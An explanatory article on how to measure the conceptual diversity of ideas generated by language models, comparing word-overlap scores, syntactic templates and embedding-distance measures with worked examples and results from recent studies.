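# Measuring conceptual diversity in AI-generated ideas beyond surface text overlap

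## What makes a set of ideas diverse?

Idea diversity is the degree to which the ideas in a set differ from one another. Scholars of psychology and management have long studied it in brainstorming groups and innovation contests. It has drawn wider attention since people began asking large language models for product concepts, story plots and research proposals. A model can easily produce a thousand suggestions, but these may contain fewer distinct ideas, because two suggestions can propose the same thing in entirely different words.

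The set whose diversity someone wants to measure is an *idea pool*: all the answers to one prompt, for example, or every note from a team's workshop. Its *conceptual diversity* is the number of different underlying concepts it contains, together with how evenly they occur, whatever the wording. Suppose a city asks for ways to cut rush-hour traffic and receives four replies:

- A: "Charge drivers a fee to enter the centre at rush hour."
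- B: "Make peak-time motorists pay when they cross into downtown."
- C: "Pay drivers a bonus to avoid the centre at rush hour."
- D: "Let office staff start work at staggered times."

A and B share no words, yet both describe a congestion charge. A and C share eight of their eleven words but work differently. A charges people who drive in, which raises revenue for the city, while C pays people who stay out, which needs a budget.

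### Four levels of difference

The number of ideas in this pool depends on the level at which one counts.

| Level | What can differ | Groups in the pool | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The words themselves | A / B / C / D | 4 |
| Approach | The mechanism by which the idea would work | A, B / C / D | 3 |
| Family of approaches | The kind of lever the mechanism pulls | A, B, C / D | 2 |
| Framing | The assumption about what the problem is | A, B, C, D | 1 |

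A, B and C all change the price of a trip, and D changes the working day. All four rest on the assumption that the problem is peak demand, meaning too many people want to drive at the same hours. Someone who blamed blocked lanes instead might propose towing broken-down cars faster, which would add a second framing to the pool.

Variety at one level is weak evidence of variety at another. Rephrasing idea A a hundred times would add new wording to the pool but no new approach. Deciding which ideas share an approach also takes some judgment. A transport economist might group A and C because both put a price on driving at eight in the morning, while a city treasurer would keep them separate.

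### The pool and the single idea

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), a series of studies on new products for college students, treats diversity as a property of a set of two or more ideas. Quality and novelty are properties of a single idea, and similarity is a property of a pair. The paper illustrates similarity with an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser and a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack. The book holder and the riser are similar because both ease the strain of reading with an adjustable stand. The strap is unlike either because it addresses thirst.

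To measure novelty, the same researchers asked people how novel each product seemed relative to other products they had seen. This compares each idea with products outside the pool, so every idea can score as novel even if many of them are alike. If nobody in a city had heard of a congestion charge, a judge there who read A and B separately would rate both as highly novel. Something similar happened when Terwiesch and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini model generate student products: a disproportionate share of the ideas centred on desk organizers, though any one of them might have been clever. A pool can also be diverse without containing anything new, such as one with an umbrella, a bicycle lock and a cookbook.

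### Which differences count

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) examines homogenization, a fall in a pool's diversity when its contributors use the same model. Rios-Sialer argues that no universal notion of diversity can determine which level matters, and that diversity has meaning only relative to the differences stakeholders have chosen to care about. For example, "Man bites dog" is close to "Dog bites man" in syntax, but Rios-Sialer places it near the Spanish for "he is crazy" in meaning.

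The paper turns this into a procedure. Stakeholders first name the features they care about, which the paper calls structures. Each structure $i$ has a scoring function $\alpha_i$ that gives any text a number from 0, for a text without the feature, to 1, for a text that fully has it. The average score over all the texts $y$ that a model could produce for a prompt $x$, weighted by their probabilities, is the model's default for that feature:

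$$\langle\alpha_i\rangle(x)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\alpha_i(y)$$

Outputs are homogeneous in a given respect when they cluster around the default. In the traffic pool, A and B score 1 for "takes money from drivers" and C and D score 0, an even split. All four score 1 for "treats peak demand as the problem", so the pool has no diversity in that respect.

Rios-Sialer tried the method on roughly 200 short love stories about a nurse, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three other models labelled the stories. The average score was 0.73 for a female nurse and 0.02 for a male nurse, and the couple was of different sexes in 99% of the stories. A reader interested in plot or setting might have found more variety in them.

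This flexibility makes the choice of features, in Rios-Sialer's words, "always opinionated". Two teams can measure the same pool, report opposite results and both be right, so a diversity score means little unless it is reported with the features used to compute it. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, narrow the choice by basing it on the task. They list eight kinds of task and, for each, the difference a user would find meaningful. For a riddle, it is the creative elements; for a design problem, such as a comfortable room that uses little energy, it is the solution strategy. Rush-hour traffic is also a design problem, so their scheme would count the three approaches in the pool but would not capture the framing they all share.

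### One ideator and many

An *ideator* is one independent source of ideas, either a person or one fresh session with a model. A pool of ideas can be diverse because each ideator's ideas range widely, or because ideators differ from one another. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) traces these two kinds of diversity to different causes.

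Diversity between ideators depends on knowledge partitioning, which means that each person holds a small and idiosyncratic share of what humanity knows. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows migration seasons, while a sedentary software engineer might think of a workout app that plays like a game. Fixation, the tendency of early ideas to constrain later ones, limits diversity within an ideator. A planner who starts with a congestion charge may go on to suggest a parking levy and a fuel tax, which also rely on price.

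To separate the differences between ideators from the range of ideas within each one, Deng and colleagues had 99 people and 99 fresh sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products, one after another. A model then labelled every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product form, with 28 possible categories in all. Nothing earlier in a session can influence a first idea, so the spread of first ideas shows how much ideators differ from one another. The rate at which a session adds new categories over its ten ideas measures the range within it. That rate was nearly the same for people and GPT-4o, at about 1.02 new categories per idea out of a possible 3. But the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. For the newer model gpt-5.6-sol the figure was 4.2, and ten identical ideas would have covered 3. A single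 session therefore covers about as wide a range as a single person, but different sessions begin with much more similar ideas than different people do.

The way someone collects ideas affects the diversity of the pool. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked for one idea from each of many independent GPT-4o sessions instead of asking for long lists, diversity fell sharply. A plausible reason is that a model writing a list can use its earlier items to avoid similar ideas, even as those items pull it toward their own themes, while a model in a fresh session has no earlier items to avoid.

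### Sampling, temperature and post-training

A language model writes one *token*, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the text ends. Rios-Sialer pictures every possible text as a path from the root of a tree, where the model assigns a probability to each path.

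Every fresh session with the same prompt starts at the same point in that tree. A hundred sessions are therefore a hundred draws from one distribution, and if congestion charges have half the probability, about fifty sessions will propose one. A hundred people are more like single draws from a hundred different distributions. Deng and colleagues attribute this contrast first to *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a vast number of authors. The model learns the aggregate of these authors without keeping them apart. It has the birdwatcher's knowledge, but that knowledge has little weight unless the prompt calls for it. One of their results fits this account: when they gave each GPT-4o session the persona of a different, randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the first ideas of ten sessions covered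 14.1 categories, about as many as those of ten people.

The setting that users most often associate with variety is *temperature*. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula. If $Q(x)$ is the model's probability for a token $x$, temperature $t$ replaces it with

$$Q^t(x)=\frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_i Q(x_i)^{1/t}}$$

Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, a temperature of 2 flattens them to roughly 47%, 33% and 19%, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

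Raising the temperature makes ideas modestly more diverse. Terwiesch and colleagues score diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas. GPT-4o's ideas scored 0.618 at temperature 0 and 0.679 at temperature 1, while the students' ideas scored 0.773. Deng and colleagues found that, among 990 ideas, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of distinct category combinations from 89 to 97, compared with 209 for people. At 2.0 the output was often garbled. Temperature acts on the next token, so raising it probably replaces the word "fee" with "charge" more often than it replaces the idea of a fee with staggered working hours. Some recent models don't support changing the temperature. The gpt-5.6-sol model has no temperature setting, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave the parameter out.

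*Post-training*, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions and suit human preferences, narrows the distribution further. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank example texts and training then favours outputs that resemble the higher-ranked ones, according to Anthropic's glossary. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories beginning "Once upon a time" from models before and after post-training, and reports that their content was substantially less diverse afterward. Larger post-trained models were generally less diverse than smaller ones.

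*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy from each point in training. Across 15 tasks, the two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the original model's diversity of meaning, while their variety of wording held steady or rose. On creative writing, one version's word-variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it told more similar stories in more varied language. A version that went straight to reinforcement learning, without the usual stages of imitating examples and learning from preferred answers, kept 93% of the original's diversity of meaning on average.

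Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity is set during training and that changes made when the model is used cannot reverse it on their own. This conclusion is broader than their main test supports, because the test suppressed the models' written reasoning but did not change the prompts. The persona experiment changed only the prompt and recovered much of the variety between sessions, although it used a different model and task.

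### When diversity is worth having

Terwiesch and colleagues treat diversity in their setting as a means to a better best idea, "not a goal in itself". A firm that collects product ideas can discard the bad ones, so the best ideas matter more than the average, and a pool with more variance is more likely to contain an exceptional one.

The argument is strongest when nobody knows in advance what will work. Suppose each approach to the traffic problem has a one-in-five chance of success, independent of the others. Ten phrasings of the congestion charge still give the city a 20% chance, while ten different approaches give it 89%. Now suppose that all ten depend on the peak-demand framing, and that this framing has an even chance of being wrong. The city's chance drops to about 45%, and adding more approaches that depend on the same framing cannot raise it above 50%. Deng and colleagues point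 out that later development can improve the candidates in a pool but cannot restore diversity that was missing at the start.

A more diverse pool does not necessarily contain better top ideas, though. In the student-product study, students wrote 200 ideas and GPT-4 generated another 200, which were less diverse. Prospective customers rated how likely they were to buy each product, and 35 of the 40 top-rated ideas came from GPT-4. Students' ideas tended to receive lower ratings the further they were from the nearest GPT-4 idea. A higher average rating can outweigh lower diversity, at least when shoppers judge short descriptions.

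For other tasks, responses should agree. Jain and colleagues give the example of asking which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, where any variation in the answer is an error. A model asked how many divisors 196 has should always answer nine, though its method may vary. They warn that pushing a model toward diversity on a historical question could lead it to misrepresent the events. Rios-Sialer also accepts that some homogenization is desirable, citing toxicity, where developers want every response to score zero.

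Some of the diversity that post-training removes is dispensable because it consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from narrowing among correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers made up 38% of the lost diversity on a set of short programming problems and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

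## What do word-overlap scores measure?

The simplest way to compare ideas is to count the words they share. Word-overlap scores measure *surface overlap*, the proportion of words or word sequences that two texts have in common, without using a model of meaning. Most use *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, "rush hour" is a 2-gram and "at rush hour" is a 3-gram.

### The main scores

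*Jaccard overlap* treats each text as a set of words. It divides the number of words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

Analysts often remove function words such as "a", "to" and "the" first, because almost any English sentence contains some. In the traffic pool, that leaves idea A (the fee) with *charge, drivers, fee, enter, centre, rush, hour*, and idea C (the bonus) with *pay, drivers, bonus, avoid, centre, rush, hour*. A and C share four of their ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.4. A and B both describe a congestion charge but share none of their remaining words, so their overlap is 0. The score therefore rates the pair that repeats an idea as more diverse than the pair that doesn't. B also overlaps more with C than with A, because B and C both contain "pay", although motorists pay in B and are paid in C.

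*Distinct-n* scores a whole pool at once:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

A pool that never repeats an n-gram scores 1. The four traffic ideas contain 39 words, 29 of them different, so their distinct-1 is 0.74.

ROUGE-L and BLEU come from summarization and machine translation, where developers compare a system's text with a human reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. For A and C this is "drivers a to the centre at rush hour", eight words. A common version of the score doubles that count and divides it by the total number of words in both texts, which gives 16/22, or 0.73.

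BLEU measures the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in a reference text, usually for n-grams of one to four words. It takes the geometric mean of those shares and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. For A against C, the shares are 8/11, 5/10, 3/9 and 2/8, which gives a BLEU score of 0.42.

*Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, introduced self-BLEU, which uses the other members of a pool as the references. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it, for a pool $S$, as

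$$\text{self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\;S\setminus\{s\})$$

A high value means the pool is repetitive. The value depends heavily on the maximum n-gram length. One system in the Texygen comparison scored 0.95 when BLEU used sequences of up to two words and 0.49 when it used sequences of up to five.

The *compression ratio* uses file compression. Programs such as gzip shrink a file by replacing a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares many of these scores and supplies software for them, joins all the texts in a pool $D$ and computes

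$$\text{CR}(D)=\frac{\text{original size of } D}{\text{compressed size of } D}$$

Here a higher compression ratio means more repetition. *SPA* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to language models, describes its ratio as lower for redundant text, so readers need to check the direction before comparing values between papers.

On the traffic ideas, all of the scores that are easy to work out by hand make the same mistake:

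| Score | A and B (same approach) | A and C (different approaches) | More diverse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, all words | 0 | 0.57 | Lower |
| Jaccard, content words | 0 | 0.40 | Lower |
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Higher |
| Distinct-3 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Higher |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 0.73 | Lower |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.42 | Lower |

### Length and pool size

Lexical scores also depend on the length of the text. Longer texts reuse more words, so distinct-n, which divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number, tends to fall as a text grows. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to psychologists of the 1940s, who used the same ratio to study children with communication disorders and saw it fall as a child spoke more.

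Sample length can greatly change the share of different words in a text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares samples of about 8 million words each, and different words made up 1.5% of the human text and 0.6% of the model text. The traffic pool's 74% is about fifty times the human figure only because four sentences leave little room for repetition. The gap between the human and model samples is meaningful because they are the same size.

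Liu and colleagues correct for this by changing the denominator. If $N$ is the number of different words, $C$ the total number of words and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, their score is

$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The new denominator is the expected number of different words in $C$ random draws from a vocabulary where every word is equally likely. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used, the expected count for a pool of 1,000 ideas of 100 words each is about 29,400. Ordinary distinct-1 would divide by 100,000, so it could never exceed 0.31. For the 39 words of the traffic pool, the expected count is 38.98, so the correction changes almost nothing. Real words are not equally likely, and Liu and colleagues found that even the corrected score fell as texts got longer on Twitter data.

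Differences in length can reverse a comparison between models. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* scored summaries of 500 news articles by six models. StableLM wrote the longest summaries, averaging 133 words, and had the highest compression ratio, 2.72 compared with 2.54 for Llama-2. After the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, StableLM's ratio was 2.39 and Llama-2's was 2.96. Truncation also introduces bias because it keeps only the openings, where a stock introduction would take up much of the remaining text.

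Other researchers cut texts to a set length before scoring them or compare scores only among texts of the same length. *SPA* discards texts under 100 words, cuts the rest to exactly 100 and scores 105 texts per method for each source article. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) keeps texts whole. It builds a table of typical scores at each word count from 800,000 model-written stories, then reports which tenth of the range a new story's score falls into for its word count.

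Self-BLEU also depends on pool size. As *Machine Translation Weekly 38* (2020) explains, BLEU counts an n-gram as correct if any of the references contains it. With A as the only reference, 8 of C's 11 words match. Adding B as a reference raises this to 9, because B contains "pay". A large pool therefore tends to have a higher self-BLEU than a small one from the same source. Averaging the score over separate pairs avoids this effect, and some papers call that average self-BLEU too.

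### Different words, same content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether lexical scores reflect differences in content. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, making them as different as possible in content and structure, and then to choose one response and rephrase it five times. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one worker's rephrasings included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful".

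Across three writing tasks, the rank correlation between distinct-n and whether a set was varied or rephrased was only 0.33 to 0.57. A correlation of 1 would mean that every varied set outscored every rephrased one, or as nearly so as ties allow. In a separate test on model-written text, distinct-n correlated at 0.76 to 0.91 with the temperature setting. Distinct-n tracks the changes that temperature makes, which Tevet and Berant conclude are mostly changes in the form of the text.

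The crowdworker test was designed to be difficult for lexical scores, because the workers had to vary their wording in both conditions. When people or models are not trying to avoid repetition, new content usually means new words. Tevet and Berant consider it almost impossible to vary content without varying form. A very low diversity score is therefore more informative than a high one, at least for longer texts. In a one-line idea, though, a few words can change the whole approach, as "fee" and "bonus" do in A and C.

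Incoherent text can also score high. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, had models write sets of four sentences around given words, and subtracted self-BLEU from 1 so that higher values meant more diversity. GPT-4-turbo's original sets scored 0.80 on average. When two of the four sentences were paraphrases of a third, the score fell to 0.63, so it reflected some of the repetition. But shuffling the words of the original sentences into nonsense raised their average to 0.97.

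A word-overlap score can rate a repetitive set as more diverse than a varied one, even when both are fluent. One set about a couple, a dog and a park described different situations, including a walk without the dog, and scored 0.49. Another set kept describing the couple walking the dog, with the phrases rearranged, and scored 0.59.

### A version for research proposals

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) adapted distinct-n to research proposals written by groups of AI agents. Research proposals repeat many words for reasons unrelated to their ideas. In this study, for example, every proposal needed a title, a motivation, a hypothesis and a method. Ordinary distinct-n would count the resulting stock phrases as repetition.

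Their version first puts all words in lower case and removes function words, along with academic boilerplate such as "paper", "method" and "results". It then forms n-grams from the words that remain and weights each one by its *inverse document frequency*, or IDF, which is high for an n-gram that few documents contain and low for one that many contain:

$$\text{WDistinct-}n(X)=\frac{\sum_{g\in U_n(X)}\text{IDF}(g)}{\sum_{g\in A_n(X)}\text{IDF}(g)}$$

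$A_n(X)$ contains every occurrence of every n-gram in the pool $X$, and $U_n(X)$ contains each distinct n-gram once. With equal weights, the score would be ordinary distinct-n on the filtered text.

Chen and colleagues set *n* to 3 because three-word sequences are long enough to contain the name of a method or concept. Longer sequences are nearly all unique in open-ended writing, so the score would be close to 1 for any pool and would mostly reflect phrasing.

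The paper describes the weights in one passage as coming from a separate collection of scientific abstracts, and in another as coming from the proposals themselves, pooled across all the experimental conditions. The difference matters because the second method gives a phrase a low weight when agents repeat it in most proposals, so the score partly discounts the most widespread repetition. Weights from outside abstracts would not have this effect.

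On the traffic ideas, the filtered version makes a smaller error in the same direction. A and C each yield five three-word sequences and share one, "centre rush hour", so with equal weights they score 0.9, while A and B score 1.

Chen and colleagues state that the score "is not intended as a proxy for semantic diversity". They use it alongside scores based on meaning to detect agents repeating one another's wording. They also describe it as a way to check that high semantic scores do not come from wordy rephrasing of the same ideas. The score is poorly suited to this check because rephrasing an idea raises it too.

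### Copied phrases and boilerplate

Lexical scores work best when the problem is repeated wording. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* counts 16 uses of "despite these challenges" and more than fifty of "I began to" in a book written by a language model. An editor can confirm these counts by searching for the phrases, but it is harder to confirm a judgment that two chapters feel alike. The same program also gives the same text the same score every time.

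Different programs may compute different scores for the same text, even when they use the same measure. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recalculated a competing system's scores from its published outputs because the two projects had implemented the measures differently.

Some lexical scores also take little computation. Compression takes one pass through the text, whereas the time needed to compare every pair roughly quadruples when the pool doubles. For roughly 50,000 training instructions, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that the pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours. It recommends reporting the compression ratio with self-BLEU and a count of four-word sequences that recur across texts, because the three are not strongly correlated, so they detect partly different kinds of repetition.

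### Repeated grammar

Texts can repeat a grammatical pattern even when their words differ. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they call *syntactic templates*. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

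The method tags every word in a collection by part of speech and treats the 100 most frequent tag sequences of a given length, from four to eight tags, as templates. It then computes three scores: the compression ratio of the tags, the share of texts with at least one template, and the number of templates per word. In summaries of film reviews, 95% of model-written texts contained a six-tag template, compared with 38% of human texts. Across different sampling settings, the share for one model, OLMo-7B, stayed between about 96% and 98%.

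Length explains part of the gap between models and people. Per word, GPT-4o and OLMo-7B used almost exactly as many templates as the human summaries (0.041 and 0.040), but Llama-3-70B used nearly four times as many. Genre also matters. Because medical reviews follow a formula, 83% of the human-written ones contained a template.

Part-of-speech templates can reveal copying that exact matching misses. Shaib and colleagues found that OLMo-7B sometimes reproduced a passage from its training data with synonyms swapped in, such as "timid, recursive" for "shy, redundant". Exact matching identified 5.3% of the sampled passages as memorized, and template matching identified 6.4%.

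Later studies also found more varied grammar in human writing. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that people use recurring expressions in more varied sentences than models do. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), human journalists differed more in grammar from one another than from a model, which resembled an "average" author.

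*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses templates to assess how a story is constructed rather than its content. In the traffic pool, A and C have the same sequence of parts of speech throughout, while A and B do not share even a four-tag sequence. Counting templates would therefore make the fee in A and the bonus in C look like one idea, and the congestion charges in A and B look unrelated.

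## What does distance between embeddings measure?

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Embeddings are meant to capture the information about meaning that word-overlap scores miss. Distances between embeddings have become the usual way to compare how diverse people's and models' ideas are.

### From text to numbers

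An *encoder* is a model that produces embeddings. It splits a text into tokens and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token based on the token and its context. Many encoders then average the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, a step called *mean pooling*. Sentence encoders have extra training on pairs of texts, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts farther apart.

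The Universal Sentence Encoder, the Google model that Terwiesch and colleagues used for their student products, turns a text of any length into 512 numbers. The individual numbers usually have no readable meaning. What matters is the direction in which the whole vector points, and *cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

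*Cosine similarity* is the sum of the products of two vectors' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Negative values are possible but rare when comparing ideas. *Cosine distance* is one minus the similarity.

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) gives two examples from the same encoder. A battery-heated coffee mug and a desk lamp with a study timer have a similarity of 0.36. A travel sewing kit and a clothing repair kit, which are nearly the same product, have a similarity of 0.82.

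### Four scores for a pool

A pool of 100 ideas has 4,950 pairwise similarities, so researchers need a way to summarize them in one number. In the formulas below, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the embeddings of the $n$ ideas, each scaled to length 1.

**Mean pairwise distance** is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

$$D_{\text{pair}}=1-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}x_i\cdot x_j$$

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used this score on 45,000 research ideas written by models. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that the sum over pairs equals the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, minus $n$. A program can therefore compute the score quickly by adding up the vectors once instead of comparing every pair.

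**Distance to the mean of the others** compares each idea with the average embedding of the rest of the pool, $\bar{x}_{-i}$:

$$D_{\text{mean}}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\cos(x_i,\bar{x}_{-i})$$

This measure comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an experiment on short stories. In a large pool, it gives nearly the same information as the pairwise score but on a different scale, because the average similarity to the mean is close to the square root of the average pairwise similarity. Terwiesch and colleagues report both for the same ideas. The students' ideas had an average pairwise similarity of 0.221 and an average similarity to the mean of 0.466, while GPT-4's ideas had 0.414 and 0.650. If these measures were reported in separate papers, a reader who compared GPT-4's pairwise score of 0.414 with the students'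 similarity to the mean of 0.466 might wrongly conclude that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse.

**Share of unique ideas** starts by linking every pair whose similarity is above a threshold $\theta$. Ideas that are connected, directly or through a chain of links, count as one:

$$U_\theta=\frac{\text{number of separate groups after linking}}{n}$$

If A links to B and B links to C, all three form one group, even if A and C are not similar enough to link to each other.

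**The Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrows from ecology, where researchers summarize a habitat by an effective number of species. It starts with a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ add up to 1. They describe how the pool is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

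$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

If all the ideas have the same embedding, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If every pair has a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are equal and the score is $n$.

These scores can differ sharply. Mean pairwise distance can be the same for a few ideas that are far apart and for many ideas at a moderate distance. Suppose one pool contains 50 copies of one idea, a congestion charge, and 50 copies of another with a similarity of 0 to it. A second pool contains 100 different ideas, and every pair has a similarity of about 0.49. Both pools have a mean pairwise distance of 0.51, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and about 20 for the second. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, the share of unique ideas is 2% in the first pool and 100% in the second.

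In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied one property at a time (the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were) and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Graph entropy, which first connects the embeddings into a network, did best overall. But the categories in their text data were Wikipedia topics, so the benchmark tests whether a measure responds to subject matter, not whether it can distinguish a fee from a bonus.

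### A repeated idea that scores as more diverse

All four scores depend on the similarities between ideas, so they can be no better than the encoder. Two pairs from Deng and colleagues' fitness-product study show how an encoder can fail.

One person suggested "eating more fruits and vegetables daily to strengthen the body". Another wrote "eat plenty of fruit every day, especially apples, oranges, bananas, and cherries". These ideas are almost the same, but the only word they share is "and", and their cosine similarity is just 0.37. That is close to the 0.36 for the heated mug and the study lamp, although the two papers may have used different encoders. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by a model, have a similarity of 0.71.

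For a pair of ideas with similarity $s$, the Vendi score is calculated from the eigenvalues $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. For the fruit ideas these are 0.685 and 0.315, which give a score of 1.86. For the kettlebell and the jump rope they are 0.855 and 0.145, which give 1.51.

| Score | Fruit and fruit | Kettlebell and jump rope |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Distance to the mean of the others | 0.63 | 0.29 |
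| Share of unique ideas, threshold 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Vendi score | 1.86 | 1.51 |

Three of the scores rate the repeated idea as more diverse than the two different products. The share of unique ideas is the same for both pairs. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because merging the fruit ideas would require a threshold below 0.37, which would also merge the kettlebell and the jump rope.

The seriousness of the kettlebell error depends on how broadly one groups ideas. The two products train the body differently, but both add sensors and an app to ordinary gym equipment, so someone counting families of approaches might reasonably group them. The error with the fruit pair is harder to defend, however broad the grouping. Deng and colleagues chose both pairs as illustrations, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

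### Shared style and shared features

Deng and colleagues attribute the high similarity of the kettlebell and the jump rope largely to the features they share: sensors, tracking and a companion app. An embedding represents the whole description, including the parts that have little to do with what makes the product different. Suppose an encoder simply averaged the parts of a text, shared features made up 60% of each description, and the remaining 40% had nothing in common. The similarity would be

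$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.69$$

Real encoders are more complicated, but the example shows how a few stock features could produce a value near 0.71 for products that differ in their main function.

The same problem could affect the traffic pool. The fee in A and the bonus in C are only a small part of two sentences about drivers, rush hour and the city centre. An encoder that correctly moves A closer to B, the other congestion charge, may still leave A very close to C.

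Writing style has a similar effect. According to Deng and colleagues, people word even similar ideas differently, which lowers their measured similarity, while a model describes different ideas in uniform language, which raises it. Both errors make the human pool look more diverse relative to the model's. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) compares several encoders on English and French texts and reports that style affects how widely embeddings spread, though topic has a stronger effect. Readability and complexity explained part of style's effect, and function words and punctuation explained less. Some encoders responded clearly to changes in style, while others barely did. In some cases, the embeddings moved closer together when the researchers expected them to spread out.

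One partial remedy is to embed the parts of an idea separately. Wang and colleagues had models write each research idea as a title, a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a validation plan, and computed diversity for each part as well as for the whole. Comparing motivations comes closer to measuring differences in framing, and comparing approaches comes closer to measuring differences in mechanism. In one condition, where the model received a central paper and some of its references, the motivations had a mean pairwise distance of 0.274 when the ideas came from the same set of papers and 0.369 when they came from different sets. Some of the extra distance may come from vocabulary, because different papers supply different terminology. Shared phrasing within each part can still raise the similarity.

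### Length and baseline similarity

A cosine similarity of 0.5 can be high for one encoder and low for another. Liu and Shu measured this on comments from two political Reddit forums, using three encoders: DeBERTa-v3, a general language model not trained for sentence similarity, and the sentence encoders BGE and mpnet. They also cut each of 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, which changed the length while holding the authors and topics constant.

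| Encoder | Average similarity of random pairs | Average similarity after cutting the comments to 10–150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.924 | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.520 | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | Varies between 0.125 and 0.151 |

DeBERTa-v3 gives two randomly chosen comments almost identical embeddings. It places nearly all text in a narrow cone, so all the vectors share a large component, and real differences between comments have little effect on the distance between them. The shared component also grows with comment length, so longer texts look more alike whatever they are about. BGE, a sentence encoder, was even more sensitive to length in absolute terms, so choosing a sentence encoder is not enough to avoid the problem.

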